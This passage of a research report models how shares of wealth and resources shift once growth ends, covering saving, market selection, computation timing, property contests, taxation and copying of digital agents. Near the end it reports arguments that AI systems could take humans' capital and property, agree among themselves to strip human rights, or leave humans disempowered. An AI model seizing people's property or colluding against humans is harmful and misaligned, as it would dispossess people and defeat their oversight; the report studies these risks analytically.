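| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Consuming before launch can lose a party anywhere from almost none to almost all of the destinations it would otherwise reach, depending on how close its nearest rival is. Humans and AI systems that share the Solar System are practically no distance apart, so they would have to launch at about the same time or agree beforehand on how to divide the destinations.

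Consumption behind the frontier costs far less. Suppose each newly settled system spends its first s years building and launching probes, and its owners can then do as they like with it. After t years of expansion, only the outermost part of the sphere still has work to do. That part is

1 − (1 − s/t)³

of the volume, or about 3s/t. If each system works for 1,000 years, then a million years into the expansion 99.7% of the territory can be consuming everything it produces without slowing the frontier at all. The Eudaimonians could therefore start filling most of their systems with good lives long before their probes reached the last galaxy, provided that those systems had no further use in the race.

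They might still choose to wait, because computers can run more efficiently when cold and the universe is getting colder. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years, the same energy might allow a trillion times as much computation as today, though he notes that other researchers have questioned this strategy and that hardware may never work at such temperatures. Stars would waste fuel in the meantime, but they give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their lifetimes. If civilisations learn to release more of the energy in matter, they could therefore postpone most of their consumption for a very long time and lose very little.

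## Can a saver still gain once every resource has an owner?

Once every reachable star has an owner, nobody can turn saved output into another star. An owner who saves starlight can use it to build more machines, but will have no energy to run them. Suppose the consumer owns 99 stars, the saver owns one, and both have secure property. If the consumer uses all its starlight every year and the saver uses none, they will still own the same stars after a thousand years. During the growth years, by contrast, if the consumer had reinvested nothing, the ratio of its wealth to the saver's would have halved each time the saver's wealth doubled.

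Once every star has an owner, a party can gain one only if another party gives one up. A saver can still gain by buying from owners who want to spend more than their income, and by keeping its fuel while other owners burn theirs.

### Selling to a more patient owner

An owner that sells 1% of its holdings every year has half left after about 69 years and less than 0.005% after a thousand. An owner that sells none of its holdings keeps them all, even if it spends all the income from them.

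In Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), people choose between these courses by comparing the interest rate with their own impatience. A family whose impatience is higher than the interest rate uses up its capital and borrows as much as lenders allow, while its consumption falls towards bare subsistence.

He then imagined a society of families that live forever and differ in impatience. Each family needs a minimum income to survive, and a large enough income gives it all the satisfaction it could want, which Ramsey called bliss. In equilibrium, every family less impatient than the interest rate has reached bliss, since otherwise it would still be saving. The other families have fallen to subsistence. For example, if 100 families share an income of 590, and subsistence requires 1 and bliss requires 50, then ten families live in bliss and 90 at subsistence.

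Economists call this division into two classes Ramsey's conjecture. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version in which nobody reaches bliss. Every household earns wages, and none can borrow against future wages. The most patient household ends up with all the capital, and the interest rate settles at that household's rate of impatience. At that rate everyone else would rather spend than save, so they own no capital and live on their wages.

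The result depends on households keeping the same impatience forever. The economist Takashi Hayashi, who calls the conjecture's implication "uneasy", also considers households whose patience can change.

How poor the impatient households become depends on how much they can borrow. In Becker's model they always keep their wages, but in Ramsey's they can pledge everything above subsistence to their lenders. Becker's borrowing limit protects them much less if machines do all the work and wages are close to zero.

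Borrowing against a star has the same effect as selling it. Suppose a star costs as much as 50 years of its light and the interest rate is 2%. An owner who borrows the full price keeps the title but owes the lender all of the star's light as interest. Anyone measuring shares of wealth after growth ends would therefore have to subtract debts.

### What a star costs when nobody can make another

When nobody can build more of an asset, its price adjusts until people are willing to hold all of it. Gârleanu and Panageas (2010), in *Young, Old, Conservative, and Bold*, study an economy with a fixed number of shares. If everyone is alike and lives forever, and there is no risk, the interest rate in their model follows Ramsey's rule, r = p + hg, where p is people's impatience, h measures how fast extra consumption loses value, and g is now the growth rate of total output. When output stops growing,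 the interest rate equals p. If impatience is 2% a year, a star then costs 1/0.02, or 50, years of its light.

If owners differ, the patient ones consume more over time and the impatient ones consume less. Total consumption can't change, so the increases and decreases have to cancel. For two owners with the same h, who consume fractions x1 and x2 of the total, this means

x1(r − p1)/h + x2(r − p2)/h = 0, or r = x1p1 + x2p2

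The interest rate is therefore the average of their rates of impatience, weighted by how much each consumes.

The table applies this to a consumer with impatience of 2% a year and a saver with impatience of 1%, both with an h of 1. The share ratio falls by about 1% a year, so it halves every 69 years.

| Year | Consumer's share | Interest rate | Price of a star, in years of its light |
|---|---|---|---|
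| 0 | 99% | 2.0% | 50 |
| 230 | 91% | 2.0% | 52 |
| 460 | 50% | 1.7% | 67 |
| 690 | 9% | 1.2% | 92 |
| 920 | 1% | 1.0% | 99 |

At first the consumer sells only about 0.01% of its holdings a year, because a saver with 1% of all income can't afford to buy more. By the end, when the saver is rich, the consumer is selling close to 1% a year. A party that owns nearly everything therefore has a long time to change its mind. If h were 2, everything in the table would take about twice as long.

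So far the saver has spent part of its income. If it spent nothing, it would trade all of its light for more stars every year. The consumer would then use all the light in the economy while its share of the stars fell towards zero. With the consumer's impatience at 2%, the two would own equal amounts after 230 years, and the price of a star would keep rising without limit. The consumer would give up no light until the saver started using its own.

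Differences in h matter much less once growth ends. During growth, a consumer with an h of 2 and no impatience spent half its income because it expected to be much richer later. Once incomes are constant, it no longer has that reason to spend early. If two owners have the same impatience, then whatever their values of h, the interest rate equals that impatience, both spend exactly their income, and neither sells anything to the other. Many heavy consumers would therefore stop losing share when growth ended, even if their tastes stayed the same.

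### Do investors with better judgement take over?

Stars could also change hands because owners disagree about the future. According to the market selection hypothesis, investors with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, find that when investors can trade claims on every possible event, an investor's survival depends entirely on patience and beliefs.

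Suppose, for example, that two equally patient investors, each with an h of 1, bet on tosses of a fair coin. One believes that heads has a 50% chance, and the other believes 60%. By the equations in Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), each head multiplies the mistaken investor's wealth relative to the other's by 6/5, and each tail multiplies it by 4/5. One head and one tail together reduce it by 4%. At that rate, the mistaken investor's relative wealth halves about every 34 tosses.

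Blume and Easley combine errors of this kind with impatience in a survival index. With impatience p, it is

survival index = −p − Σ q ln(q/b)

where q is the true probability of each event and b is the probability the investor gives it. Everyone whose index is below the highest eventually ends up consuming almost nothing. In the coin example, the sum for the mistaken investor is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.02

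With one toss a year, the mistake has the same effect as two extra percentage points of impatience. A mistaken investor with impatience of 1% would therefore outlast an accurate one with impatience of 4%.

These results suit an economy without growth, because the proofs assume that total income stays within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley note that the conclusions still hold if income grows slowly but may fail if it grows quickly. The investors in their model receive new income forever, but the losers still end up with almost nothing to consume because they have already sold their claims to that income.

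*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that survival can also depend on risk aversion, and that mistaken investors disappear extremely slowly. Even a slight difference in preferences can let a mistaken investor dominate. Slow selection still matters to someone who plans to own stars for billions of years. If two owners' survival indexes differ by one part in a million a year, the ratio of their wealth halves about every 700,000 years.

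Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, allows investors to differ in beliefs, learning and habits as well as impatience. Only one survives in the long run, and the interest rate approaches what it would be if that investor were alone. An investor who wrongly dismisses a useful public signal as noise can outlast one who trusts it far too much.

The hypothesis can fail if investors can't trade claims on every event. Blume and Easley show that tastes can then affect who survives. For instance, investors who wrongly expect a disaster might save so much that they outlast better-informed rivals. Real markets don't offer a contract for every event, so good judgement probably helps investors survive but doesn't guarantee that they will.

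### Why newcomers can stop the concentration of wealth

Most of these results assume that the same owners live forever. In Gârleanu and Panageas's main model, people die at random, and newborns start with the same resources whatever their preferences. Patient people still build up wealth faster during their lives, but no group ends up with everything.

A simpler calculation, in which newcomers inherit instead of earning wages, gives a sense of how much turnover this takes. Suppose 2% of owners die each year and their holdings go in equal parts to new patient and new impatient owners. Between deaths, the wealth of impatient owners falls by 1% a year relative to that of patient ones. The impatient group's share, S, stops falling when its losses equal its gains from inheritance:

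0.01 × S × (1 − S) = 0.02 × (0.5 − S)

In the solution, the impatient group keeps 38% of the wealth. The patient group gains more when owners live longer. The impatient group's share falls to about 5% if only 0.1% of owners die each year, and towards zero if nobody dies.

Population growth can affect who owns capital even if newcomers start with no wealth. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study this case, assuming that everyone lives forever. Either the most patient people end up with all the capital, or some less patient people keep part of it. One reason the less patient may keep some is that existing owners have to grow richer to keep average wealth constant as new people arrive. They do so only if the interest rate is above the rate at which the most patient owners discount the future, and it can be high enough for less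 patient people to save too. Government debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

New arrivals can also cause mistaken beliefs to persist. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer (2020) model people who bet on a signal whose true probability is the average of everyone's opinion. Nearly all disagreement disappears within about 75 rounds if people live forever, but if newcomers who ignore past results occasionally replace them, disagreement never ends and the market doesn't favour accurate beliefs. Some people become very rich through lucky bets, even though everyone receives the same income.

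In all these examples, newcomers either bring wealth with them or have an income. If every resource already has an owner and machines do all the work, newcomers may have neither wealth nor income. A new digital agent may start with only what its maker gives it.

### Burning fuel or keeping it

Owners can lose share without selling anything, because stars and other matter are fuel, and owners who burn it have less left. Suppose the consumer starts with 99% of all fuel and burns 1% of what it has left every year, while the saver starts with the other 1% and neither burns it nor adds to it. After about 460 years they have equal amounts, and after a thousand the consumer has less than half a percent of what remains.

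The consumer has also wasted its fuel if that fuel would have been more valuable later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that it would have been far more valuable. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls in proportion to temperature. The radiation that fills space is now about three degrees above absolute zero (3 K), and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a final temperature of roughly 3 × 10^-30 K, at which each joule could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as today.

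Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations might therefore gather resources and then sleep through the warm era. They call this aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and offer it as a possible explanation for why astronomers see no aliens. The gain from waiting is so large that the mass of the Earth alone could power more computation later than burning the whole observable universe could now. A saver that owned 1% of all fuel and waited could do about 10^28 times as much computation as a consumer that burned the other 99% today.

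Even reversible computers can't avoid the limit entirely, because they must correct errors, which requires erasing bits. Using energy slowly still helps after the wait, because a civilisation's waste heat warms its computers. When that heat sets their temperature, using energy at a ten-thousandth of the rate gives ten times as much computation in total.

The wait has to end because the universe will cool only to a final temperature. If it cooled forever, a civilisation would always do better to postpone using its fuel and so would never use any. Sandberg and colleagues also give an earlier time when it might make sense to start, about 270 billion years from now. By then space will have cooled to 10^-8 K, and quantum effects will cause more errors than heat. Starting then would reduce the gain to a factor of about 300 million.

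Even the full gain, a 10^30-fold increase in output over 1.4 trillion years, is a return of only about one part in 20 billion a year. Someone with impatience of 0.5% a year, the median in the expert survey on discounting, would have to be a hundred million times less impatient to wait for it. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a civilisation could pause its own minds, so that the wait felt like an instant. They also doubt that advanced civilisations should discount wellbeing merely because it comes later. Pausing would still take good coordination, since some members might prefer to spend now, and property would have to be very secure while its owners slept.

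Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that the basic resource for computation is negentropy, and that temperature isn't what limits computation today. Negentropy measures how far a system is from its most disordered state, and one bit of it can erase one bit of error at any temperature.

An owner who has a hot body and a cold one can use the heat flowing between them to drive an engine that clears a computer's memory by moving its disorder into the cold body. This works until both bodies are at the same temperature. None of the disorder has to go into the background radiation, so waiting for space to cool doesn't increase the number of bits the owner can erase. Sandberg and colleagues in effect assumed that all the disorder must go into the background.

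Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting pays only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. The number of bits it can then erase is proportional to

R − 1 − ln R

where R is the temperature of its matter divided by that of space. If R is 2, the result is 0.31. If the civilisation waits until space is a thousand times colder, R is 2,000 and the result is 1,991, about 6,500 times as much. A civilisation that instead uses each small difference as soon as it appears gets almost nothing beyond the first 0.31, because the gain from each step is proportional to the square of the fall in temperature. Ten steps a tenth as large therefore yield only a tenth as much in total.

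Even then, an owner with spare matter could avoid waiting by building a container to trap background radiation and using the radiation as another reservoir. Cold, inert matter would therefore still have value, and a patient saver might gain by buying it from owners who saw no use for it.

The objection seems right about the present universe, which is full of temperature differences. But it holds only for machines that waste almost nothing, and an owner that let its heat escape into space would lose a good deal by acting early. Bennett and colleagues also warn that their model is crude and that the background's finite capacity to absorb heat could undermine both arguments.

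If they are right, a consumer that starts with 99% of the fuel and uses it efficiently can still do 99% of all the computation that ever takes place. However, it loses its share of the remaining fuel, and with it any influence over the distant future.

### What rules against selling would change

A rule against selling stars would stop a patient party from buying out an impatient one. If a consumer that owned 99% put half its holdings into a trust that could never sell them, its share couldn't fall below 49.5%, however impatient its members became.

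The rule would also have to cover loans and leases. At an interest rate of 2%, the first 100 years of a star's light are worth 86% of its price, so leasing a star for 100 years is almost the same as selling it. If an owner could lease its stars for only a year at a time, it could give away no more than about 2% of their value.

Such rules prevent useful trades as well as harmful ones. An owner might want to exchange a distant star for a nearby one, or borrow after an accident. A rule could allow exchanges of equal value, but it is harder to allow emergency loans without also letting impatient owners borrow for consumption.

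People's mistakes strengthen the case for restrictions. When two investors bet because they disagree, both expect to win, and at least one of them is wrong. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare markets when people disagree like this, and describes circumstances in which limits on borrowing or trading may be desirable. Unequal restrictions don't necessarily ruin the people they bind. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) consider investors who can trade only some of the available assets. If these investors are equally patient and have correct beliefs, and each can make every trade open to those more restricted, they all survive.

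A ban on selling could backfire with fuel, because an impatient owner that can't sell may burn it, whereas a patient buyer would have kept most of it. Borissov and Pakhnin, in *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, find that when people privately own a resource that can run out, the patience of the most patient determines how fast the economy uses it in the long run. In the published version, they also consider public ownership, where a majority vote sets the rate. Patient people then can't buy control of the resource, and an impatient majority can vote to use it up.

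To preserve shares of the remaining fuel, a rule would therefore have to limit burning as well as selling. It could let owners use only the light their stars give off naturally, which uses up very little of the stars' mass.

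## What if ownership can be challenged?

So far, this report has assumed that owners lose property only by selling it or using it up. But a title to a star is worth something only if other people respect it or the owner can enforce it. Others can dispute the first claim to an unowned resource or try to take the resource later.

### Claiming what nobody owns yet

A country could end up with nearly all resources even if its economy never grew faster than its rivals'. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military strength could seize unclaimed resources, especially the sunlight that misses the Earth. If it took the whole Solar System, it would control more than 99.9% of all resources and could plausibly go on to control everything beyond the Solar System.

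A leader's gain depends on how countries divide the claims. If each country claims in proportion to the size of its economy, a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the Solar System. Claiming then changes nobody's share, but it can make a temporary share permanent. In Davidson's example, a country produces 90% of world output because it is ahead in technology. Other countries would normally catch up once technology reached its limits, but they can't if the leader has already claimed 90% of the Solar System.

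If being first or strongest counts for more than size, a country with 60% of output might take more than 90% of the Solar System. Davidson thinks this is plausible but doesn't try to settle it. Other countries could foresee that such a leader would dominate them, so they would have good reason to resist unless the leader could convincingly promise to respect their sovereignty.

A heavy consumer's share depends greatly on when the claims are made. Suppose a consumer starts with 99% of all wealth, spends half its income, and can claim in proportion to its wealth. It gets 99% of the Solar System if the parties divide it today, 10% if they wait until the economy has doubled 13 times, and almost nothing after 44 doublings. If the wealthier party takes everything instead, the consumer gets it all by claiming before about the eighth doubling and nothing if it waits longer. A consumer that spends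 a tenth of its income stays wealthier for about 61 doublings, so it can wait much longer.

### Dividing space before anyone can use it

Lawmakers could end the erosion window early by dividing resources before anyone can use them. If governments divided the Sun's future output today according to present wealth, the consumer would own 99% of the sunlight however little it reinvested afterwards. The saver might still build most of the solar collectors, but it would have to pay the consumer for the sunlight they used. As unused sunlight ran out, those payments would grow to take most of the collectors' income.

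Keeping an unused claim is also a way of saving. The claim pays no income, so investors will hold it only if they expect its price to rise about as fast as other investments grow. An owner who keeps it is therefore reinvesting its whole return. This protects the owner's share of wealth, unless the owner sells part of the claim each year to pay for consumption.

No such titles exist today. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids countries to appropriate outer space or the bodies in it by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use or occupation. But countries remain free to use space, and they keep ownership of whatever they launch. Whoever first fills the best orbits around the Sun with collectors will have most of the sunlight without taking any territory. The treaty may therefore let whoever builds fastest get the largest share, which favours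 the saver.

The treaty also doesn't clearly settle who owns material mined in space. A 2015 US law lets US citizens own what they extract from asteroids, and the Artemis Accords, a US-led agreement from 2020, treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. A United Nations working group is due to finish drafting recommended principles for space resources in 2027, but they won't be binding. A country can also leave the treaty on a year's notice, which is less time than Binder's automated economy takes to double.

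The essay *on owning galaxies* criticises a recent debate about how to divide galaxies equally, so that most humans don't end up with "mere continents or major planets". An equal division would protect people who save little, at least at the start, but its effect would depend on who counted as a person. Any early division also has to last until someone can use the resources, and by then the strongest party may not be one that agreed to it.

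### A contest over existing property

Economists often describe struggles over property with a contest function, which turns each side's spending into a result. In Hirshleifer (1989), *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, the basic version is

side 1's success / side 2's success = (C1/C2)^m

C1 and C2 are what the two sides spend, and m measures how decisive the contest is. Success can mean either a side's chance of winning the whole prize or its share of the prize. The formula covers lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns as well as wars. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, point out that spending also matters when nobody fights, because the terms of a settlement depend on what each side could expect from a fight.

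Suppose every star has an owner, the consumer has 99 stars and the saver has one. In each round, the consumer uses a tenth of its income for its own purposes and spends the other 90% on the contest, while the saver spends everything on the contest. If m is 1 and the two then redivide all the stars in proportion to their spending, the share ratio falls from 99 to 89.1 in the first round and by a tenth in every round after that. Parity takes n rounds, where

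99 × 0.9^n = 1, or n = ln(99)/−ln(0.9) = 43.6

The saver therefore overtakes the consumer in round 44. If ownership can be challenged, the consumer's share can start falling again after saturation, much as it did during growth. The loss is slower if less is at stake in each round. If only a tenth of each side's stars are up for redivision each time, parity takes about 420 rounds.

The result is very different if a single winner-take-all contest settles ownership for good. The consumer then wins with a probability of 89.1/90.1, or 98.9%, compared with 99% if it had consumed nothing. So consumption hurts the consumer most when rivals redivide property repeatedly.

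### Decisive contests favour the larger side

The slow decline over 44 rounds depends on m being almost exactly 1. For any m, each round changes the share ratio from R to (0.9R)^m. In the table, the consumer again starts with a 99% share.

| Decisiveness m | Consumer's share after one round | Later rounds | Starting share above which the consumer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | Falls to 47% and stays there | 99% is too much to keep |
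| 1 | 98.9% | Falls below 50% in round 44, then towards zero | None |
| 1.1 | 99.3% | Rises towards 100% | 76% |
| 2 | 99.99% | Rises towards 100% | 55% |

When m is above 1, a lead in spending produces a larger lead in the result, which pays for an even larger lead in spending in the next round. For a consumer with 99% of wealth, an m above about 1.024 is enough to outweigh consuming a tenth of its income. The winner-takes-all claims Davidson describes would need a much more decisive contest, with an m of about 5.4 to turn 60% of world output into 90% of the Solar System.

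Skaperdas and Vaidya say that economists usually assume m is no larger than 1, which guarantees that the model has a stable solution. That makes the assumption convenient but doesn't show that it holds in real contests. Hirshleifer notes that in battle, a side gains enormously when its forces go from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. At the extreme, where m is infinite, the larger side always wins.

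The example also fixes how much each side spends, but real parties can choose. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith explain in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer parties often gain on richer ones because it makes sense for them to fight harder. The richer side gains only if the contest is decisive enough.

A rich party that cares about how much it has, rather than its share, may choose to let its share fall. Suppose the consumer has 99 units of resources and the saver has 1. Each divides its resources between production and fighting, and they share the output in proportion to what they spent on fighting. If m is 1, the saver does best to spend its whole unit on fighting, and the consumer does best to spend only 9. The remaining 90 units produce output, of which the consumer gets 81 and the saver gets 9. The consumer could keep 98.9% of the output by spending 90% of its resources on fighting, but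 so little would be produced that it would get only 9.8.

### When defence is easier than attack

In Skaperdas and Vaidya's version of the formula, one side can have a built-in advantage, such as better weapons or favourable terrain. If m is 1, the consumer that spends 90% of its income on the contest can keep its share constant only if its spending is about 11% more effective than the saver's. In a lawsuit, the advantage might come from a court that is good at recognising the rightful owner.

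The current owner can also have the advantage. Suppose the consumer spends 0.9 units guarding each star, and a star changes hands only if an attacker outspends the guards there. A saver with an income of 1 could take a star by spending all of it on the attack. If each unit of defence could stop two units of attack, the consumer would need only half a unit at each star and could consume half its income without losing any stars.

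That works only while the saver is small. A saver with ten stars could send ten units against one of the consumer's, and 0.9 units of guards would have to be more than eleven times as effective per unit as the attackers to stop them. The saver is much less safe at the start, because the consumer could send almost 90 units against the saver's only star. A large owner therefore needs a much smaller defensive advantage to be safe than a small owner does.

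Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, examine whether property can become completely secure. Their model separates weapons for attack from fortifications, and they focus on the case where nobody spends on attack.

In Hirshleifer's basic formula, by contrast, peace can't last. If neither side is armed, the smallest amount of spending wins everything. He therefore proposes an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio:

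side 1's share = 1/(1 + e^(k(C2 − C1)))

Here k takes the place of m, and a side that spends nothing still keeps a share of the prize. In his example, the prize is worth 100 and k is 0.04. If neither side has spent anything, the first unit raises a side's share by one percentage point, which is worth the one unit spent, and each further unit raises it by less. Both sides therefore spend nothing and keep half each.

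Hirshleifer thinks this version fits conflicts with places of refuge, poor information and tired victors. An interstellar war, with years of travel between battles, might well be like that, but a fight over one computer network might not.

Protecting property is also expensive, even when it is reasonably secure. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that conflict, including non-violent conflict such as lobbying and litigation, costs far more than the usual estimates of the economic damage from taxes and trade barriers. If the consumer has to spend 5% more of its income on guards and lawyers than the saver does, its share of wealth falls as fast as if it had spent that 5% on itself.

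### Taxing or blocking the saver

A saver is also at risk if ownership can be challenged. While the saver owns 1% of everything, a consumer with the other 99% may be able to tax the saver or stop it from expanding. Christiano has noted that people facing a rival who only wants to spread can either expand as fast as the rival or join with others to stop it. Similarly, Wei Dai wrote in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post that if humans can't match the strategies of unaligned AI systems, it might make more sense for governments to work together to prevent such systems from arising.

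A tax stops the consumer's share of wealth from shrinking only if it falls more heavily on the saver. If both pay the same tax rate on their income and the consumer still spends a tenth of what is left, growth slows, but the consumer loses as much share as before each time the saver's wealth doubles. To hold the ratio of their wealth steady, a government would have to take a tenth of the saver's income in tax and leave the consumer untaxed. If the consumer spent half its income, the tax on the saver would have to be 50%.

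Trammell and Patel favour a high and progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They argue that redistribution should become easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less fair than wages. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, but they note that it would still let capital become completely concentrated.

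A progressive tax could also speed up the fall in the heavier consumer's share. If that consumer were a single owner with 99% of all wealth, it would pay the highest rate. The tax would protect humans as a group only if each human were taxed separately and most savers were richer than most humans.

Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring everyone to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth or income, which works like a 100% tax on saving above some level. To stop the heavier consumer's share of wealth from falling, the rule would have to make savers spend as large a fraction of their income as the consumer does. A minimum of 5% of wealth, like the one for American foundations, would be less than 9% of income at a 58% return. Savers might get around the rule by counting investments, such as research, as spending.

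Both policies slow growth, and savers can move their capital elsewhere. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax on capital. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, it will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. In time, capital might also move to international waters or space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

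A tax therefore needs wide international support. Today, other countries can punish a tax haven at little cost to themselves because its economy stays small. If capital can grow without workers, the haven might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope AI will make tax agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous.

The consumer also has a limited time to act. If power follows wealth, the consumer can no longer impose the tax once its share of wealth falls below half. It would have longer if votes didn't depend on wealth, provided the government still obeyed voters.

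### Would humans keep the power to tax?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts that humans would keep either their capital or their control of the state. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, he argues that capital will probably end up with AI systems and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. He says fast technical change creates new kinds of capital, which AI systems will understand better than human investors will. He adds that buying a little of everything won't protect humans, because outsiders will struggle to tell what the new assets are worth.

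He cites Beren (2024), who argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that humans won't by default stay in charge of a competitive AI economy as a class of owners, even if they own everything at the start.

Worse advice would erode humans' share of wealth by lowering their returns. If capital owned by humans earned half as much as capital owned by AIs, humans who spent nothing would lose share as fast as a consumer that earned equal returns and spent half its income. Trammell and Patel assume instead that anyone with the same budget can eventually buy equally good AI advice. Kulveit's argument therefore depends on whether humans can get advisers that are as capable as their rivals' and serve them faithfully.

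Kulveit's other objection is that humans control the state for several reasons besides their economic importance. Officials and soldiers are human, citizens can revolt, and elections give voters formal power. He expects AI to weaken all of these at roughly the same time as labour's share of income falls.

Trammell and Patel suggested that people might keep some power even when nobody needed their work, because they could still cause great destruction, for instance with biological weapons. Kulveit replies that such weapons are far more dangerous to people than to a state that runs on machines. He adds that if the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to reduce or confine its human population.

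This is a strong objection, because differences in effectiveness can matter far more in a contest than differences in spending. Suppose the consumer still owns 99% of everything and spends 90% of its income on the contest, but each unit of the saver's spending is a hundred times as effective. If m is 1, the consumer's share falls to 47% in the first round. Consumption alone would have taken 44 rounds to bring that share below half.

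### Why a stronger party might still respect property

The strongest party might still gain more from trade than from theft. Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence that wants as much as it can get and finds that it stops short of taking everything under surprisingly weak conditions. If humans can flee to a rival AI, competition limits how much any one AI can take. If they can't flee, the AI that rules them benefits from keeping them productive. Even an AI with no long-term stake may prefer trade if humans can withhold future production.

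Suppose humans produce 100 units if the AI takes nothing, and output falls by one unit for every percentage point it takes. The AI then gets the most by taking half, which leaves humans with 25 units. But this incentive protects only what humans produce. If machines do all the work, humans may have little output to withhold, and an AI could take the stars they own without losing anything it wanted from them.

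Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, propose giving AI systems basic private law rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades that benefit both, and each side would have more to lose from violence. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways.

Fast growth would weaken this incentive unless the gains from trade grew too. The more an AI can earn on capital, the more tempting it is to seize human property and invest it instead of collecting a fixed yearly gain from trade.

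In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that theft would also damage the thief's own property. The other 49 American states could change the law to take Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion, and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't take it mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere and ruin the economy. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he applies this argument to AI systems that own property and depend on the same legal system as humans. These systems might also worry that if humans lost their rights, they could be next.

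How much protection this gives depends on how much the stronger party already owns. Suppose a party with a share S of all wealth can take everything else, but doing so destroys a fraction L of the total. It gains only if the fraction that remains, 1 − L, is larger than S. If AI systems own 99%, they lose by taking the last 1% if doing so destroys more than 1% of all wealth. If they own 1%, they gain by taking the rest even if doing so destroys 90% of the total. Humans would therefore be in most danger if AI systems became powerful enough to take their property while still owning very little themselves.

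Assadi's argument is also weaker if AI systems can take human property without making their own less secure. They might agree on a rule that removes only humans' rights and trust one another to keep it. Fear of losing their own property later would still restrain them if each generation of AI expected a more capable one to replace it, but not if progress had stopped and newcomers posed no threat to the strongest systems.

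Property might also survive because AI systems follow instructions. A commenter on *on owning galaxies* defends this as one possible scenario among many. The commenter sees a strong possibility that future systems will follow the spirit of their developers' specifications, as today's systems do, rather than redistribute everything according to some ideal of the good. If so, property would last as long as the specifications protected it, and anyone able to change them could also reassign ownership.

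## Does copying of digital agents keep shifting shares after growth stops?

Copying can keep changing the make-up of a population of digital agents long after growth stops. But it changes who owns what only if votes, payments or the safety of property depend on how many agents of each kind there are.

Suppose a data centre has room for a million digital workers, and whenever one leaves, a copy of another takes its place. If one type of worker produces copies more often than the rest, it fills more vacancies than it leaves and gradually takes over, though the total never changes.

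Biologists describe this process with the replicator equation, which Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, applies to the spread of values. If a type makes up a fraction x of the population and copies itself at rate f, and the average rate for the whole population is F, then

dx/dt = x(f − F)

If there are only two types and one copies itself faster by s, the right-hand side becomes s × x × (1 − x). This gives the same logistic curve that a heavier consumer's share follows during growth.

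Call the time it takes to replace the whole population once a turnover. Suppose a type starts at 1% of the population and has a 1% advantage per turnover. The others outnumber it 99 to 1, and each turnover multiplies its ratio to them by 1.01. It reaches parity after n turnovers, where

1.01^n = 99, or n = ln(99)/ln(1.01) = 462

| Advantage per turnover | Turnovers to parity | Time with yearly turnover | Time with daily turnover |
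|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 4,600 years | 12.6 years |
| 1% | 460 | 460 years | 15 months |
| 10% | 48 | 48 years | 7 weeks |

A type with an advantage soon overtakes the others even if it starts out very rare. If it begins as one in a billion agents and has a 1% advantage per turnover, it needs about 2,080 turnovers to reach half the population, or less than six years if turnover is daily.

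Daily turnover is a plausible assumption for software. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. Owners would have an economic reason to do this often. In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of emulated human brains, most workers are temporary copies that exist only for one short task.

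The copying rate in the equation includes copies made by other people. If employers choose which minds to run, the type they like best will spread fastest, even if it has no wish to spread.

### Uploads and falling wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out what copying would do to wages. An upload is a software model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether she is copied, but agrees to a copy if it would find its life worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than the lowest wage she would accept, another copy is worth making.

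A few uploads who reason this way are enough to push lawyers' wages down nearly to the lowest that any one of them will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers could then be copies of a single person. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost and whatever extra it took to get two productive workers to compete.

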